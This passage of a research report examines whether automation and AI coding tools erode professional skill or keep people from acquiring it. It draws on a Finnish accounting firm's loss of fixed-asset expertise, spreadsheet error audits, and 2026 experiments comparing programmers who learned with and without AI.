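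For the comparison with code, the model's most important assumption is that once a machine can do a task, the expertise behind it is "no longer needed anywhere in the economy." This is nearly true for adding up a column. But Autor and Thompson also list identifying discrepancies among the accounting clerks' routine tasks that computers increasingly took over. A program can flag a payment that doesn't match an invoice, but if it matches a payment to the wrong invoice, only someone who can find discrepancies without it will notice. The model includes no such person because its machines don't make mistakes.

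Her absence wouldn't show up in pay, either. Suppose two clerks both earn $18.17 an hour, but only one would notice the wrong match. Their employer has no reason to pay them differently until a wrong match costs the firm money, and may not know which clerk would catch it.

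## What accountants forgot and what spreadsheet users got wrong

An employer could find out which of its two clerks would catch a wrong match by taking the software away, but employers rarely do. One Finnish company did so in 2015 for unrelated reasons. The following year, in interviews about automation in general, three of its accountants mentioned to researchers that they were struggling with work the old software used to do.

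### The program that filled in the tax form

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same team, describes it at greater length. The company sells accounting services and has nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants forgot how to handle fixed assets, which are things a business uses for years, such as vehicles and machinery. Accountants spread the price of these assets over several years and call each year's share depreciation. In Finland this is notoriously complicated, because a company's accounts and its tax return can show different depreciation for the same asset.

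Suppose a client buys a van for €30,000. It writes off €6,000 a year in its accounts, but for tax it deducts a quarter of the remaining value each year. In the first year it deducts €7,500 for tax, €1,500 more than in its accounts. In the second year it deducts €5,625, which is €375 less than in its accounts, so the running difference falls to €1,125. Somebody has to work out that difference every year for every asset and enter it in the balance sheet. If nobody does, the accounts and the tax returns no longer reconcile, and after a few years it is hard to find where the discrepancy began. Official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

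According to the later paper, a specialised program did almost all of this from 2008 to 2015. (According to the earlier one, the company used it for over a decade.) An accountant entered the price and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated both sets of figures and filled in the tax form. It also drafted answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, and an accountant whom the researchers call Mary pasted them into her replies.

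The company took some precautions. The program could show how it reached its figures, its maker told users about changes in the law, and one accountant took outside courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely looked at the explanations, and Amy often stopped listening during training because the program would apply the new rules whether she knew them or not. The accountants sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. They saw no reason to worry, because mistakes had been common when they did the work by hand and now the tax office seldom wrote to them about errors.

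### The step nobody knew was missing

In 2015 managers moved everything to a single general system to simplify the company's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The colleague who had taken the courses disliked the decision and soon left.

The accountants had asked for features beforehand, but managers ignored some requests, and the accountants didn't know what else to ask for. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," Amy said. For example, it had entered the running difference between accounts and tax. The people planning the new system didn't know what that function was for and left it out as a "luxury feature." One accountant recalled that a year passed before anyone noticed that nobody was making the entries.

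Clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match, and one client wanted to know how it could trust the company's figures. The company had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the tax reports.

The accountants knew their program was gone, but they didn't know everything it had done, so they didn't look for the missing step. A programmer could be in the same position if her coding agent had always set a minimum of one page for customers with no orders and she had never noticed. After switching tools, she wouldn't think to ask for that minimum.

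Sue, one of the accountants, had worked at the company for 15 years and had handled fixed assets before the program arrived, so her uncertainty about how to do the work manually was skill atrophy. Amy started at about the same time as the program and never learned the manual method. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published in June 2026, describes the accountants as having forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which is true of Sue but not of Amy.

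Getting the skill back was hard work. The accountants could still open old client files in the retired program, so they copied its tax form into Excel and worked backwards to find out how it had reached its figures. They studied the law and asked colleagues in other departments. The company ran workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants said their skills were clearly improving. Much of that time had passed before they discovered the problem, and they were relearning alongside their ordinary jobs, so full-time relearning would probably take less than two years.

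The company later tried again to automate some of the repetitive work, but it now expected each team to understand what the software did. Its accounting manager favored automation because margins in outsourced accounting are so thin, but he was glad that his staff could again tell when a number made no sense.

### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback loop. When people find a task burdensome, they can make it easier by practising until they are good at it, which is slow, or by handing it to a program, which helps at once. Handing it over makes them complacent, and they assume all is well without checking. They then pay less attention to the steps of the work, to changes in the rules and to whether the results are right. Their skill declines, which makes the task harder to do by hand and gives them even more reason to rely on the program.

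Managers were part of a second feedback loop. The program saved time and did no visible harm, so they encouraged accountants to attend training but didn't require it, and nobody assessed the accountants' skills. As a result, the accountants became even less attentive.

The program's good qualities made this worse. It was almost never wrong, so no mistake prompted anyone to check it. Because it could explain its reasoning, the accountants felt safe relying on it, even though they hardly read the explanations. Programmers may behave the same way, since Osmani says that almost nobody uses the learning modes of AI coding tools for production work. If the loop is real, it should also speed up as coding agents improve. A programmer whose agent breaks something every week will keep checking it, but she may stop if it goes six months without a mistake.

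The loop is a plausible reading of interviews, but nobody has measured it. Only four interviewees had lost skills themselves. They were describing events from years earlier, and nobody had tested them before or after the loss. The researchers showed their model of the loop to other accountants, who found it relevant to their work, but that doesn't establish that the causes run in this order.

We also can't tell from one company how common the problem is. The loss was noticed only because this company stopped using its program, and a company that kept the same program would seem fine whether or not its accountants could still do the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested comparing similar companies, some that had kept the same software and some that had dropped it, which would be a much better test.

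Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience. Amy's case gives that fear some support, but it is weak evidence for a forecast about a whole profession because her program applied fixed rules to a narrow task.

### Errors in most spreadsheets, or in some

The accountants relied on a program that was right, but spreadsheets let people write their own small programs, which are often wrong. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent years collecting evidence of these errors.

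*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists seven audits of spreadsheets in real use. Auditors found errors in 24% of the 367 sheets, but in 91% of the 54 examined since 1997. The overall figure is low mainly because 273 of the sheets came from a 1992 audit that counted only errors large enough to raise a tax bill. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) leaves out that audit, adds 30 newer sheets and reports errors in 94% of 85 sheets.

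The 94% may be too high. Commercial auditing firms did most of these inspections, which took several days per sheet, and a company is more likely to pay for that if the sheet is large or already looks suspicious. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) found a lower rate in 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. That rate may be too low, because volunteers chose the sheets and were supposed to pick ones they understood well.

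| Spreadsheets examined | Number | Share with errors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field audits, 1987–2000 | 367 | 24% | Panko |
| Field audits from 1997 on | 54 | 91% | Panko |
| Intensive inspections, 1995–2001 | 85 | 94% | Panko |
| Laboratory exercises | 1,170 | 51% | Panko |
| Volunteers' working sheets | 25 | 64% | Powell and colleagues |

Powell and colleagues also checked each suspected error with the person who built the sheet, then corrected it to see what changed. Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because the formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value. At most 11 of the 25 sheets contained an error that altered any result, though one such error changed a result by more than $100 million.

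People did not take more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake could at worst have given somebody two shifts in a row. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions in tax were hard to understand and prone to error. None of the five spreadsheets from a small consulting company with strict standards had errors, so faulty spreadsheets are not inevitable.

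These figures are no guide to today's error rate. The newest sheets in the table are nearly twenty years old, and auditors disagreed about what to count as an error. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* points out that the frequency of errors depends on how they are defined, the setting and whether the sheet is finished.

Even so, a small error rate per cell can make errors in results common. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko reviewed, people working alone got 3.9% of cells wrong. If a result depends on 25 cells, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.961^25, or about 63%. For 100 cells it is 98%.

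Professional programmers make mistakes about as often as spreadsheet users. In four large collections of industrial code, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines contained an error. But Panko reported in 2000 that software developers put about a third of their effort into formal testing, after which only 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still contained errors. People who built spreadsheets rarely tested them, and the professionals' advantage came mostly from testing.

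Panko also reports that experience with spreadsheets made no significant difference to error rates, but the evidence is thin. In the direct comparison he cites, students with little or no experience made errors in 35% of their sheets, and those with at least 250 hours made them in 24%. The experienced group had only 17 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

### Confident and wrong

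People don't test their spreadsheets partly because they think the sheets are right. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 80 students who had taken a course on spreadsheets build a two-year income forecast. Of the 35 who worked alone, 86% made an error, but on average they put the chance that they had made one at 18%. When Panko later asked students who had worked alone whether they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands. Students who worked in threes made errors in only 27% of their sheets, though they had expected 13%.

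The experiment excluded accounting and finance students, who might have done better. But experienced people were overconfident too. In a 1987 experiment that Panko cites, nine experienced spreadsheet developers built 27 sheets, and 63% of the sheets contained errors. Every developer made at least one error, yet on average they were "quite confident" in their work.

Panko attributes this overconfidence to a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players judge their chances well because they find out after each hand whether they were right, and they study the result. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no need to study them, and they judge the odds no better than anyone else. Someone who never tests a spreadsheet seldom learns that it is wrong. Telling people beforehand how many others had failed the same exercise helped only modestly.

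The accountants had the same difficulty with feedback. They took the tax office's silence as a sign that all was well, and while their program ran, they were right. In the months between the switch and the first complaint, the balance sheets were wrong, but the silence would have seemed just as reassuring.

### One formula at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. In its own report, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). One formula understated the portfolio's Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a given period, leaving aside the very worst outcomes.

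According to Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, the formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have divided by their average. If the numbers are 4 and 6, for example, the change of 2 should be divided by their average, 5, which gives 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 10, gives 0.2. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the error halved the estimate of volatility, meaning how much prices swing, and made the portfolio look safer than it was.

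The trades caused the loss, but the formula hid some of the danger. People later disputed whether the mistake was an accident. The formula was part of a new model that the bank had formally approved, not an amateur's private spreadsheet. Like the shop's page count, it ran without an error message and gave a believable number, so only someone who understood what it was supposed to calculate could have seen that it was wrong.

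### Which finding applies to AI-written code

The accounting studies describe experts who lost a procedure, or never learned it, because a program did it for them. The spreadsheet studies describe people, many of them without training in programming, who became able to build models and built faulty ones. They wrote their own formulas and had not lost any skill, so their high error rate is not evidence of erosion. The accounting case is the relevant one for whether coding tools erode programmers' expertise, even though it rests on four people at one company.

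The spreadsheet evidence applies to people who could not program before they had an agent, such as ddrake's Lisa, who builds her own tool for hospital billing codes. Panko's error rates don't carry over to her, because an agent writes her formulas, makes different mistakes and can run tests. But she may be as overconfident as his students and as unlikely to check.

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, found some signs of this among 868 scientists who program. Those who had less experience, and those who less often used practices such as testing and code review, tended to think that AI made them more productive. The best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code a person usually accepted at once. The researchers note that spreadsheet users also overestimated how correct their results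 were. But they did not check anyone's code, and beginners may feel the greatest benefit because they do gain the most.

A professional programmer who stopped testing and reviewing could come to resemble Panko's spreadsheet users, since those habits accounted for most of the difference between them. Her error rate would then depend on how well her agents test, no matter how much she remembered about writing code.

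## Whether people who learn with AI learn less programming

Researchers heard about Amy, the Finnish accountant who never learned to handle fixed assets by hand, only because her employer stopped using its software. With programmers, they can run experiments in which they decide at random who gets an AI tool, then take the tool away and test everyone. Three teams published experiments of this kind in 2026, and all three found that people who had handed more of the work to AI knew less afterwards about the code they had just produced. It is harder to say whether this makes them worse programmers in the long run.

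### An hour with an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on other tasks while it waits for one to finish, as when a web page keeps scrolling while its pictures load. Trio has its own way of organising these tasks, so even experienced Python programmers had something to learn.

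Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and in the other they fetched records and handled the missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write both solutions in full. Then everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging. The researchers left out questions that required writing code because they didn't want syntax errors to affect the scores.

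According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the group without AI averaged 67% on the quiz and the group with AI averaged 50%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74, measured on much the same scale as the Hedges' g in the meta-analysis of programming studies by Maier and colleagues. At that size, the average person without AI would outscore roughly three-quarters of the people who had it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

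Shen and Tamkin think the difference came from the number of errors participants ran into. The median was three in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Fixing some of those errors teaches a concept. If a programmer forgets the keyword `await`, for example, Python sets up the job but never runs it, and prints a warning. To get rid of the warning she has to work out what `await` does, which the quiz covered. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. This fits Osmani's argument that failed attempts are what teach programmers, but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't control how many errors anyone met and hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance.

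More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So the experiment shows how working programmers pick up a new library, but it provides little evidence about how beginners learn to program. Even experienced programmers can fail to acquire a skill when they have to learn something new.

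The study also sampled only an hour of each person's learning, on one library. The participants got a flat $150, the researchers told them to work as fast as they could, and none of them needed Trio for a job. Someone who did need it would use it again the next day and might fill the gaps then.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

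| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
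| Had AI debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Researchers often divide such patterns into substitute use, in which AI does the work the person would have practised on, and complement use, in which AI explains, hints or checks while the person practises. For the shop's blank-page bug, a substitute user pastes in the complaint and takes the corrected line. A complement user asks how whole-number division treats exact multiples of twenty, then finds the faulty line herself.

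The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the people who had no AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The participants chose their own patterns, so these scores don't establish that people who use AI well learn as much as they would without it. A programmer who half knows the answer can ask a good conceptual question, while one who is lost pastes the error message in again and would probably have done badly without AI too. The four people who kept asking for debugging help took longer than the average person working without AI, which suggests that they were struggling.

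The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets the better half of the people who used AI against everyone who didn't. The better half of the people without AI must have averaged more than 67%. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't show cause and effect.

A smaller result is relevant to the debate about typing code by hand. Some participants pasted the assistant's code, and others retyped it. Retyping took longer, and those who did it scored no better on the quiz.

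### A game that students had to extend

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to do more damage than a chat assistant, since an agent leaves the programmer even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 54 computer science students at two American universities. The students built a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chat assistant that the researchers had deliberately restricted, so that it couldn't see the students' code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. Students in this second group had to write the program themselves.

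Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. They had to identify which functions their program contained, say what a piece of it was for, and predict what changing a line would do. Then both groups had 20 minutes to extend the game with only the restricted assistant. They had to add a reset button, colour the symbols, and let a player win by taking all four corners.

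The agent group built a more accurate game in less time but understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Students who had scored poorly on a background quiz built games as accurate as the strong students' if they had the agent, so a teacher who graded only the finished games couldn't have told the two groups apart. The weaker students still did worse on questions about their code.

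The agent users did slightly better than the others on the extension task, which makes the results hard to read as a simple loss. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent users' better starting code, because among students whose first version worked equally well, the agent users did worse. That adjustment is debatable, since the agent made the first version better. An employer who wanted a reset button would have got one from either group. The agent users also did no worse on questions about what would happen if the code changed, which of the four kinds of question are the closest to what a reviewer has to judge.

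Balepur and colleagues also distinguish understanding a program from acquiring a general skill. The agent users may have finished knowing as much JavaScript as the other students. The researchers measured something closer to Osmani's comprehension debt, which built up within an hour in people working alone.

Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chat assistant users did, but most of them still preferred the agent. Students who had used the chat assistant also preferred the agent for new tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chat assistant 2.7. One agent user rarely looked at the edits despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A student in the chat group wondered, "What's the point of learning all this", if AI could build it.

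### Two days later

A quiz straight after the task can't show whether the gap lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) twice tested 55 students at the University of New South Wales, most of them novices. The students had 30 minutes to write three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group 69%. Without seeing their code, the students then answered ten questions about the tasks, some on general concepts and some on details of their own solutions. On these questions, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%.

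After 48 hours, the scores on the same questions were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, and at about the same rate, so the difference arose during the session. By then, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 people in the search group.

The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16 minutes compared with 24. They may have learned less because ChatGPT did the thinking or because they spent less time on the problems. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

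The times make it possible to try out Goedecke's argument that a programmer who learns less per task can make up for it by doing more tasks. The ChatGPT students remembered 77% as much as the search group. Had they spent the saved time on similar tasks, they could have done 1.47 times as many and learned about 1.13 times as much in total (0.77 × 1.47). But both groups must have known some of the answers before they started. If that accounts for 20 percentage points of each score, the ChatGPT group learned 21 points' worth and the search group 33. That is 64% as much per task, which lowers the ChatGPT group's total to 0.94 times the search group's. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users scored 75% as high and saved only two minutes, so the argument fails there. The argument also requires people to spend the time they save on more programming.

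An experiment by economists avoids the problem of unequal time, though its subjects weren't programmers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Both groups spent about the same amount of time learning. On a test without AI, the students who'd had access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The first test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student, but it was in the opposite direction from the programming results.

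There are two likely reasons. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which helps when the test covers facts and concepts. But much of the practice people need when learning to program is writing code and finding out why it fails. The incentives to hurry also differed. Contractor and Reyes paid students partly for their performance and made anyone who finished early wait until 50 minutes had passed. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same and asked them to hurry, which is probably closer to normal working conditions.

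### Why the pooled studies show no loss

Maier and colleagues found an average gain in learning of 0.14. That average mixes exams that students took with AI and exams they took without it, so it does not necessarily contradict these three experiments.

The effect was 0.76 where students could use AI in the exam and −0.06 where they couldn't (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). Eight of the 11 measurements came from exams without AI. A plain average of eight results near −0.06 and three near 0.76 is about 0.16, so the small positive overall effect depends mostly on how many studies allowed AI in the exam. Maier and colleagues also rated all three studies that allowed it at high or critical risk of bias. The −0.06 estimate is the relevant one for what people can do unaided.

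Effects of 0.7 or more in the new experiments still lie well outside the interval, probably because the studies measured different things. Eight of the ten learning studies took place in courses that lasted weeks or months, with an exam at the end. A student who learned little from one exercise still had lectures and other exercises, and a reason to revise. Shen and Tamkin, like Bergh and Vassar, asked people about what they had just done, before they had any chance to catch up.

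The courses also had weaker control over who used AI. Maier and colleagues note that many of the studies recorded each student's group but not whether the student used the tool. This matters because people cheat. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did, and the researchers had to move to another platform and record screens. Suppose AI lowers learning by 0.7, but 30% of the students who should work without it use it and 30% of those who may use it don't. Comparing the two groups would then show a loss of only 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.28, which is inside Maier and colleagues' interval.

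An average near zero can also hide gains and losses. If half a class uses AI as a tutor and gains 0.4, and the other half delegates the work to AI and loses 0.5, the class loses 0.05 on average.

Not all short experiments find harm. Bergh and Vassar cite an early one in which novices learned Python with or without an AI code generator. The generator improved their code and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

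The pooled evidence makes it unlikely that merely allowing AI in a programming course does as much harm as the 2026 experiments found after a single task. Delegating work to AI could still be harmful, because few of the studies recorded who delegated. Nearly all the learning studies also used OpenAI's chat models, so the result is weak evidence about students who have a coding agent.

### Years of practice on Codeforces

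An hour-long experiment can't show how years of practice with AI affect someone's skill. To study this, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) used records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete in contests. A Codeforces rating, like a chess rating, measures how well someone does compared with other users.

The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Programmers working by hand often submit several solutions to a problem, fixing bugs after each failure. Those who paste in a generated solution often pass on the first attempt, and if it fails, they may not be able to quickly fix code they didn't write. Yao therefore combined three signs of AI use into one score: more problems solved on the first try, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a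 failure.

Most users had never reached the finals of either of two elite contests that ban AI. Among them, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or about 6% of the average gain of roughly 300 points. The link was close to zero for people who had started competing before 2019 and strongest for those who started after GitHub Copilot appeared in mid-2021, as one would expect if AI were responsible. Yao calls this erosion, but means that skill grew more slowly, which this report calls failure to acquire rather than atrophy.

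One of the two contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, is for university teams of three, who compete in person under supervision and without AI. The relationship was reversed among its finalists who had started since mid-2021, for whom a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with a *higher* team score. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had already removed people who let it do their practice, so the finalists who practised with AI were the ones who used it to learn.

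The result for finalists is fragile. It is based on 67 people. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, while the average team of these newer competitors solved 4.8. The chance of seeing a difference this large between newer and older competitors by luck alone ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on how Yao calculated the uncertainty.

The score itself has a more basic problem. The change in how people practised didn't coincide with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. People who started in the two years before Copilot practised just like those who started after it, when compared at the same stage of their careers. The change was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have helped least. Copying other people's published solutions would leave similar traces. Yao did rule out the possibility that the score simply picks out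 better programmers, because stronger users scored slightly lower on it before AI.

Ratings are also relative, so the 18 points show that some users fell behind others, but not whether everyone on the site is learning less than people used to. The study is suggestive evidence at best that AI slows learning, but it is the only one here that follows people for years.

### Who manages to use AI as a tutor

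The effect may depend on how people use AI and how much they already know. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), which combines a field study with two laboratory experiments, found that students who let an LLM replace some of their exercises got through more topics, while students who used it as a tutor understood each topic better. LLMs helped students who already knew a lot and harmed those who knew little. These comparisons came from exploratory analyses, so they are less certain than the experimental results. When left to choose, students tended to use the LLM to replace exercises.

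Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that found a similar split. AI improved everyone's drafts while they had it. On a later task without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had AI. The juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly than in the comparison group, as if some had learned from AI and others had let it do the work.

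Using AI as a tutor is also a skill. One of Bergh and Vassar's students asked ChatGPT to reply with questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation went in circles and contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second task, whereas a student who simply pasted in the instructions would have finished all three with a high mark. Today's models would probably be better tutors. Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the material and accepted the answer, while the other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't compare what the two groups remembered. That would have been the most useful comparison in the experiment, even though the students chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT.

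All this is worrying for beginners, who have the most to gain from a patient tutor but are the least able to question it or notice that they are only copying.

Chess is an encouraging precedent. Yao cites research finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the gain going to weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to think of their own moves, and because contests banned computers, they had to learn to play without them. A programmer who gets working code from an assistant skips the equivalent step of working out the solution.

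### Teaching designs that leave the practice in

The best-tested remedy comes from Turkish high-school mathematics. In an experiment that Yao summarises, students who practised with a standard ChatGPT interface got grades 48% higher on their practice problems and 17% lower on an exam without AI. Other students used an AI tutor that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of full solutions. Their practice grades also rose, and they did not do worse on the exam. The researchers assigned the tools, so the difference can't come from better students choosing better habits. The hints prevented the harm, but there is no sign that they raised exam grades. Nobody has shown the same for programming with a coding agent.

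In another design, students still write the code themselves and the AI comments on it. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) reports that in a course that used an LLM as a code reviewer, 80% of students agreed that it had improved their coding skills and 73% that it had helped them understand good practice. Students' opinions are some evidence, since the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment correctly judged that they understood less. But these students had just taken a programming course, and many of them would presumably have felt that their skills had improved even without AI.

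Balepur and colleagues would rather change the agent, and suggest that it could refuse lazy requests or nudge the user to look at the code first. In their study, students who pasted the task description into the agent answered 65% of the comprehension questions correctly, while those who rephrased it in technical terms answered 74% correctly, although the two groups had started with similar knowledge. Students who approved changes one file at a time scored 78%, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the students who checked each file had known more to begin with, and they still scored below the average of students who had written the code themselves.

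*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIELD, a prototype built at the consulting company Accenture. SHIELD runs beside a coding agent and looks for things the programmer may not have understood. In the paper's example, a payment system keeps failing to deliver a message, and the agent changes the code so that it waits longer after each failure, by a slightly random amount. SHIELD queues a question asking the programmer to explain the idea behind the change. If her answer shows a gap, she gets a short lesson and later a second question to check that she learned it. The software keeps a map of what she knows so that it doesn't question her about things she already understands.

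Mehra and colleagues haven't yet tested SHIELD on users. Their main difficulty may be getting people to open the queue, which they made optional to avoid interrupting work. Balepur and colleagues' students, after all, wanted the agent even though they knew its drawbacks. A compulsory version would face the same problem, because programmers who dislike an agent that refuses their requests can switch to one that doesn't.

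Universities can avoid this problem by testing people without AI. A committee at MIT, whose advice Yao quotes, suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it. Students then have a reason to make sure they are learning. Yao's finalists fit that idea, but Yao can't tell whether a contest without AI makes people practise better or only selects those who already practised well.

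The test also has to matter to the person taking it. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew they would have to take a quiz alone, but nothing depended on their score, and half of the 24 AI users in the table let the assistant do the part that would have taught them Trio.

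## Whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have

Jarett Malouf says he lost an ability he once had, so experiments on learning can't settle his case. To check a claim like his, researchers would have to test experienced programmers before they adopted AI and again a year or two later, without AI both times. No such study seems to exist yet.

Two 2026 studies come close to testing whether experienced professionals lose skills. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote substantially more code and also deleted significantly more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found that their attention shifted modestly towards checking. Both describe how people work with AI, not what they could do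 without it. A project at Syracuse University is studying whether experts who use AI keep their programming skills, but it is still at the pilot stage. It is starting by collecting academics' and graduate students' accounts of particular incidents.

In June 2026 Scientific American reported that reliance on AI degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers. Its evidence for engineers was Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which measured failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of one. It had a before-and-after comparison for physicians, so medicine is a better field than programming in which to look for skill loss.

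### What programmers say about working without AI

Programmers' own accounts mostly come from essayists such as Malouf and Osmani, who wrote because they had noticed a decline. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use*. They asked 119 software practitioners in 17 countries to imagine arriving at work to find their LLM tools gone. Forty-five said their work would be slower or harder. Another 35 expected little or no effect, including one who would "switch to Google and Stack Overflow." Nineteen treated the LLM as their default source of help, and one of them would wait for it to come back.

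Slower work isn't evidence of lost skill. Suppose a programmer needed ten minutes to fix the page-count bug before she had an agent, and two minutes with one. Then she loses the agent. If she needs ten minutes again, she can truthfully say that her work is five times slower, though she has lost no skill. If she needs half an hour, her skill has faded. She would probably give the same answer to the survey in both cases.

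METR began repeating its 2025 productivity trial in August of that year, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. It again told them to do a random half of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part on those terms. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, but probably included the keenest users of AI.

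A programmer who refuses to work without AI may still be able to. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Given that difference, a programmer whose skills were intact would refuse too. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people another reason to refuse. Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Most people who take an Uber can still walk, though someone who hasn't walked anywhere for years may be badly out of shape. METR was studying how long tasks took, not whether its developers had lost skills.

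### Polish doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspicious spots on the screen, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

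The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the tool. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

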